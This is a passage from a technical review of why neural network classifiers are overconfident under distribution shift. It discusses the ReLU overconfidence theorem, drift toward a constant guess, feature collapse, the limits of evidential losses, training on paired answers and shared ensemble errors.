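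The existing results fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by widening the range of training topics while keeping the number of questions fixed, as Su and colleagues did with varieties of animals and objects. Researchers could train copies of one model to predict their own accuracy, each on 80,000 questions drawn from one, four or sixteen subjects. They would test all the copies on other subjects, using only questions where the original model's consistency is above 0.9, and measure how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. The test subjects should be equally distant from all three training sets because, otherwise, a wider set is more likely to include something similar to the test questions.

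If the AUROC on these questions rose steadily with the number of subjects, the models must have had a signal that they didn't learn to use from narrow training. If it stayed near 0.5, researchers could train a target probe on labelled questions from the test subjects to check whether the signal takes a different form there. If that probe also failed, they would need to change the pretraining text to find out whether the same architecture could have learned such a signal.

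## Checking for limits set by the architecture or the loss

Varying the training data can provide evidence against a representational limit, but it can't easily show that one exists, because an untried dataset might have worked. The best evidence for a limit therefore comes from mathematical arguments about what an architecture can compute or what a loss can reward. These arguments depend on conditions that don't always hold for the failures researchers have measured.

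### Certainty far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of networks predicts with almost 100% confidence if the input is extreme enough. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They can have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, so the class includes standard ResNets.

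A network of this kind is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the logits are

$$z = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ depend on the region. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves along a straight ray away from the origin. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and later return to it, so the ray eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

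$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The difference grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax depends only on such differences, so the probability of the top class approaches 1. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is almost always true of a trained network, and it covers almost every direction.

Suppose the logits of two classes differ by $0.5\alpha - 2$ far along a ray. The network's confidence is 0.50 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 20$. A temperature of 4 lowers the confidence at $\alpha = 20$ to 0.88, but it still reaches 0.99 by $\alpha = 40$, and no fixed temperature can stop it from approaching 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

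The proof doesn't use the training data or the loss, so this is a limit of the architecture. Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have it. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

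However, the theorem requires inputs of unlimited size. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It doesn't apply to ordinary language models either, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. The theorem could explain overconfidence in a network that reads a sensor with no upper limit, but not overconfidence on photographs of unfamiliar animals.

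To find out how extreme an input has to be, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest number that gave 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks' confidence was still above 95% for nearly all the images. The theorem can't explain this result, because the corrected images are no longer on the ray.

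The researchers then kept the same architecture but added noise images to the training set and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variation with the highest confidence and penalised high confidence on that variation instead. The table gives average confidence for the CIFAR-10 network, where 0.10 is the lowest possible value.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
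|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The training therefore caused the high confidence on valid noise images, since the same architecture could give them the lowest possible confidence without losing accuracy. The theorem's limit remained, and multiplying noise by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median multiplier needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

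The last row of the table matters more for everyday use. Confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things didn't change, so training on noise didn't teach the network to respond to unfamiliar inputs in general.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Other experiments seem to contradict the theorem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on shifted inputs often move towards a fixed value. This value is close to the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

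$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, $f^*$ is the list of class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class a probability of 0.10.

Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets. They measured the size of each shift by training a small classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant guess. Predictions also moved toward the constant guess in networks that predict a number and a margin of error. In these networks the predicted margin grew under shift, so shift does more than make all of a network's outputs smaller.

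A layer multiplies its features $\phi$ by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, called biases. The explanation is that training adapts $W$ to the directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller than for a training input. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

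Suppose the difference between two logits is $3h_1 + 0h_2$. A familiar image has features $(2, 0.2)$, which gives a difference of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar image has features $(0.3, 1.9)$. This vector is about as long, but it lies mostly along $h_2$, which has zero weight, so the difference is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.71.

Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this explanation on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the shift grew, the signal $W\phi$ shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the main directions of the weights. The output they calculated from the biases of the last layers alone was close to the constant guess. They also proved that each layer of an idealised deep ReLU network comes to respond mainly to a single direction.

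The drift is compatible with the theorem because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying the unfamiliar features above by 10 gives $(3, 19)$, with a logit difference of 9 and a confidence of 0.9999. Changing the direction of the features lowered the confidence, and increasing their size raised it again. Shifts in photographs mostly change the direction, since pixel values can't grow without limit. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, which rules out the theorem's extreme inputs.

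The drift doesn't guarantee calibration. If 90% of the training examples belong to one class, the constant guess has a confidence of 0.90. Even when the classes are balanced, predictions may not move far enough toward the constant guess. Su and colleagues also used two of the eight datasets, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, in their experiments on unfamiliar varieties, where confidence fell but accuracy fell further. A new breed of dog probably shares so many features with familiar breeds that the weights still respond strongly to it.

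Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to mislead the network, and they can't yet predict when the drift will occur. The drift is a tendency of trained networks, not a limit set by the architecture or the loss. It explains why confidence falls under many shifts, but not why the fall is too small.

The loss can determine what a network does as its predictions drift under distribution shift. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points for each option in a task where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess is −3.5 points for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. Their network abstained more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

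This comparison makes the first network look better than it should, because the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above 0.80. An ordinary classifier with that threshold would also abstain more often as its confidence fell.

### Why classifiers can discard useful differences

Feature collapse can also hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one feature measures how dog-like an animal is and another describes the shape of its ears. If ear shape doesn't help predict the label, the network could set the second feature to zero without increasing the loss on any training example. An animal with very unusual ears would then have the same features as an ordinary dog.

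During long training, as the loss continues to fall, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around the class average, a pattern called neural collapse. The loss contains no term that rewards keeping the differences within a class.

Distance-preserving networks are meant to prevent the collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual condition on the features $h(x)$:

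$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2)\ \le\ \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\ \le\ L_2\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The left-hand side prevents different inputs from receiving the same features. The right-hand side prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which helps the network generalise.

Residual layers make the condition easier to meet because they add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart and their corrections differ by at most $cd$, with $c$ below 1, the outputs are between $(1-c)d$ and $(1+c)d$ apart. Spectral normalisation keeps $c$ small by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch an input.

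The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, one difference could shrink to a thousandth of its size while another grew 58-fold. A residual layer also only preserves distances between the numbers it receives, which begin as pixel values. The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to how much the images differ in meaning, which is what matters.

A network that preserves distances between inputs can still be confident far from its training data, because the usual softmax readout responds to which side of a boundary an input falls on, not to its distance from the training examples. Researchers therefore combine the distance-preserving constraint with a readout that does depend on distance, such as a Gaussian process.

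Recent tests give the constraint only limited support. Jimenez and Katzfuss left trained classifiers unchanged and looked for an earlier layer that had not yet collapsed. They excluded layers in which the ratio of within-class variation to total variation was below 0.2. From the rest, they chose the layer whose features best identified the class, then fitted a probabilistic model to those features.

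This matched or outperformed methods that retrain the network with spectral normalisation, both at detecting unfamiliar images and at estimating uncertainty on familiar ones. With it, even VGG16, an older network without residual layers, did as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. The ordinary networks had therefore kept much of the useful information in their earlier layers, even though their last layers had lost it. A constraint can help carry that information to the last layer, but the architecture can represent it without one.

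Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the opposite intervention, an extra loss that pulls the features of each class towards their centre. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937. We would expect a drop if collapse is harmful, but this one is small. Ray also trained part of the detector on house numbers and used other house numbers as one of the three test sets, so the test gives little evidence about truly new kinds of image. The experiment doesn't show whether preserving distances would have helped.

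Feature collapse probably explains some of the observed failures, including that of Su and colleagues' distance score for new varieties. The collapse comes mainly from the labels and the loss. Pretraining partly reversed it in the same architecture, so in that case it was not a limit on what the architecture could represent.

### What a loss on single labels can reward

Another argument concerns the loss and applies to every architecture. Whether training can reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty separately from its aleatoric uncertainty depends on how many outcomes the training data includes for each input.

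Suppose one bag contains only fair coins. In another, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Someone draws a coin from one of the bags without looking at it and tosses it. The table gives the probability of each result.

| Coin | One toss: heads | Two tosses: both heads | Two tosses: one of each | Two tosses: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

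If every coin is tossed only once, the two bags produce the same data. Two tosses of the same coin distinguish them.

A network could try to report the difference with a second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible chance of heads $\theta$. For the fair coins, the honest report puts all its weight on $\theta = 0.5$. For the other bag, it puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. If $Q$ is the honest belief and the network reports $R$, its expected loss on one toss is

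$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[\theta\,L(R,\text{heads})+(1-\theta)\,L(R,\text{tails})\bigr]=\bar\theta\,L(R,\text{heads})+(1-\bar\theta)\,L(R,\text{tails})$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$ under $Q$. The expected loss depends on the belief only through this average, which is 0.5 for both bags. Every report therefore has the same expected loss for both, and the honest report can't be the single best one in each case. A loss can allow the honest report to tie for best, but it then accepts a dishonest report just as readily.

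Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied this problem for losses in general, in both classification and regression. They concluded that no loss on single outcomes seems to reward honest epistemic uncertainty the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. Their theorems assume some conditions on the loss, but the coin argument holds without them if the honest report has to be the only best one.

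The problem affects a family of methods called evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a second-order distribution directly. In an earlier paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) analysed the usual loss for this, which averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. For the Brier score, with $y = 1$ for heads and 0 for tails, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim R}\bigl[(\theta-y)^2\bigr]=(\bar\theta_R-y)^2+\text{Var}_R(\theta)$$

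Any spread in the report adds to the loss. The report that minimizes the loss therefore always has zero spread, which expresses complete certainty about the coin, whether it has been tossed four times or four million.

Developers usually add a penalty that favours spread-out reports, but the size of the penalty then determines how uncertain the network appears. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best report on a scale from 0 to about 10 bits. The spread was 0 without a penalty, 4.9 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 8.2 with a weight of 10, although the tosses supported only one reasonable level of uncertainty.

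Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the reported uncertainty with how much an estimate would vary across different training sets. They point out that tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. An evidential network can therefore be useful for detection even though the size of its reported uncertainty means little.

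The argument concerns what the loss can reward, but a learner can also get epistemic uncertainty from a prior, as a Bayesian learner does. The argument also assumes that nothing else connects the outcomes, but if a learner assumes that similar photographs have similar label probabilities, single labels for many similar photographs can work like repeated tosses of one coin.

This also explains why the small transformers trained on repeated tosses of the same coin could learn to be uncertain about the coin. After one head, the correct probability of another head is 0.5 for a coin from the first bag and 1 for a coin from the second bag, so a network gets a lower ordinary cross-entropy loss if it treats the bags differently.

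The loss argument doesn't explain why classifiers are overconfident under shift. Calibration requires only that the total probability be right, and ordinary losses reward that. An overconfident network gets the total wrong, whatever the mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a network to predict two independent answers to each input, such as the labels two people give the same photograph. The network can use the first answer when it predicts the second. If it already has the right probabilities for that input, seeing the first answer won't change its prediction, so a change shows that the network's own estimate was missing something about the input.

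For an answer $y$ to input $x$, the estimated epistemic variance is

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the second answer is $y$ if the first one was. For heads, a fair coin gives $0.5 \times (0.5-0.5) = 0$, and a coin from the other bag gives $0.5 \times (1-0.5) = 0.25$. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the predictions of pairs are calibrated, $\hat V$ equals the average squared difference between the network's probability and the true one. If $\hat V$ is 0.0025 for a group of inputs, for instance, the network's probability is within 0.23 of the truth for at least 95% of them.

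The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each photograph. The networks had to predict the share of people who would choose each label and estimate their own squared error. The comparison methods received the same two labels per photograph, but as separate examples. One of these methods, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process readout.

| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
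|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The harder task had more classes, and the middle of each photograph was scrambled. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled, but its estimated error stayed the same. SNGP gives the clearest comparison, because both versions used the same kind of network and had the same actual error on the first task. SNGP underestimated that error tenfold when trained on separate labels, but estimated it almost exactly when trained on pairs.

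The second version differed mainly in the form of its data and how the loss used it. It needed a larger output layer to predict pairs, but its hidden layers were of the same kind. These networks are therefore not inherently unable to report epistemic uncertainty. Having two answers per input isn't enough, since the comparison methods had them too. The loss also has to score the two answers together.

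The same idea works for text, where an answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of $\pi$. They divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the network had received the same statement as a first answer. A ratio near 1 means that the first answer made no difference, so the low probability came from the variety of phrasings. For a digit that the network hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.25 for the statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for the statement that it is even. The network wasn't perfectly calibrated, and the ratio sometimes rose above 1, which the theory rules out.

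Training on pairs doesn't solve distribution shift. The guarantees assume that new inputs come from the training distribution, and on an unfamiliar input a network may wrongly treat the first answer as uninformative. The method also adds little if every input has one clear answer. If all labellers agree that a photograph shows a dog, the second label is a copy of the first. The photographs of unfamiliar breeds and most trivia questions have one clear answer, so a lack of paired answers is unlikely to explain overconfidence on them.

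### Errors that ensembles share

Ensembles avoid the problem of second-order losses because they measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between networks. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty and argues that this disagreement captures only part of the total.

| Source | Meaning | Does an ensemble's disagreement measure it? |
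|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best possible network of this design differs from the truth | No |
| Estimation bias | Trained networks differ from that best one in a consistent way | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of training data would have given a different network | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Other starting weights or another order of examples would have given a different network | Yes |
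| Distributional uncertainty | The inputs in use come from a different distribution | Only where the members happen to disagree |

The members of an ensemble share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Their predictions then agree, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low.

The mistake can also look like randomness in the data. Suppose the true value at some input is 1.0, with a noise variance of 0.01, and every member predicts 0.4. The average squared error is $0.6^2 + 0.01 = 0.37$. A network trained to predict the size of its own errors will estimate the noise variance at about 0.37, although 0.36 of that comes from the wrong prediction, which better training could correct.

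Jiménez and colleagues showed this with artificial data. The true curve changed rapidly on the left of the input range, where the data had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the data were noisy. An ensemble failed to learn the curve on the left, yet its members made similar predictions there. It overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty in the region where its predictions were worst.

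They then trained ten networks on each of 20 new samples of the data to measure how much the predictions actually vary. The ensemble's disagreement matched the variation that comes from the randomness of training but missed the variation from the choice of data. Ensembles whose members train on resampled data also underestimated the variation. Comparing all 200 networks still couldn't reveal a mistake they all shared, since detecting one requires knowing the truth.

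This is a limit of methods that infer uncertainty from disagreement, and the architecture is only a small part of it. Approximation error depends on the architecture, but a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues expect estimation bias to matter more in practice. Estimation bias comes from limited data and from regularisation, which restricts training in ways that favour simpler functions. Labelled test data can reveal this bias for familiar inputs, but labels are usually missing for shifted inputs.

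Shared mistakes could explain why ensembles remain overconfident on some shifted data, such as the unfamiliar bacteria in Ovadia and colleagues' test. All of the ensemble's members were trained on the same ten classes and had to assign every input to one of them, so their predictions could easily fall on the same wrong class. Training an ensemble's members on different sets of classes would test this explanation, because they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.
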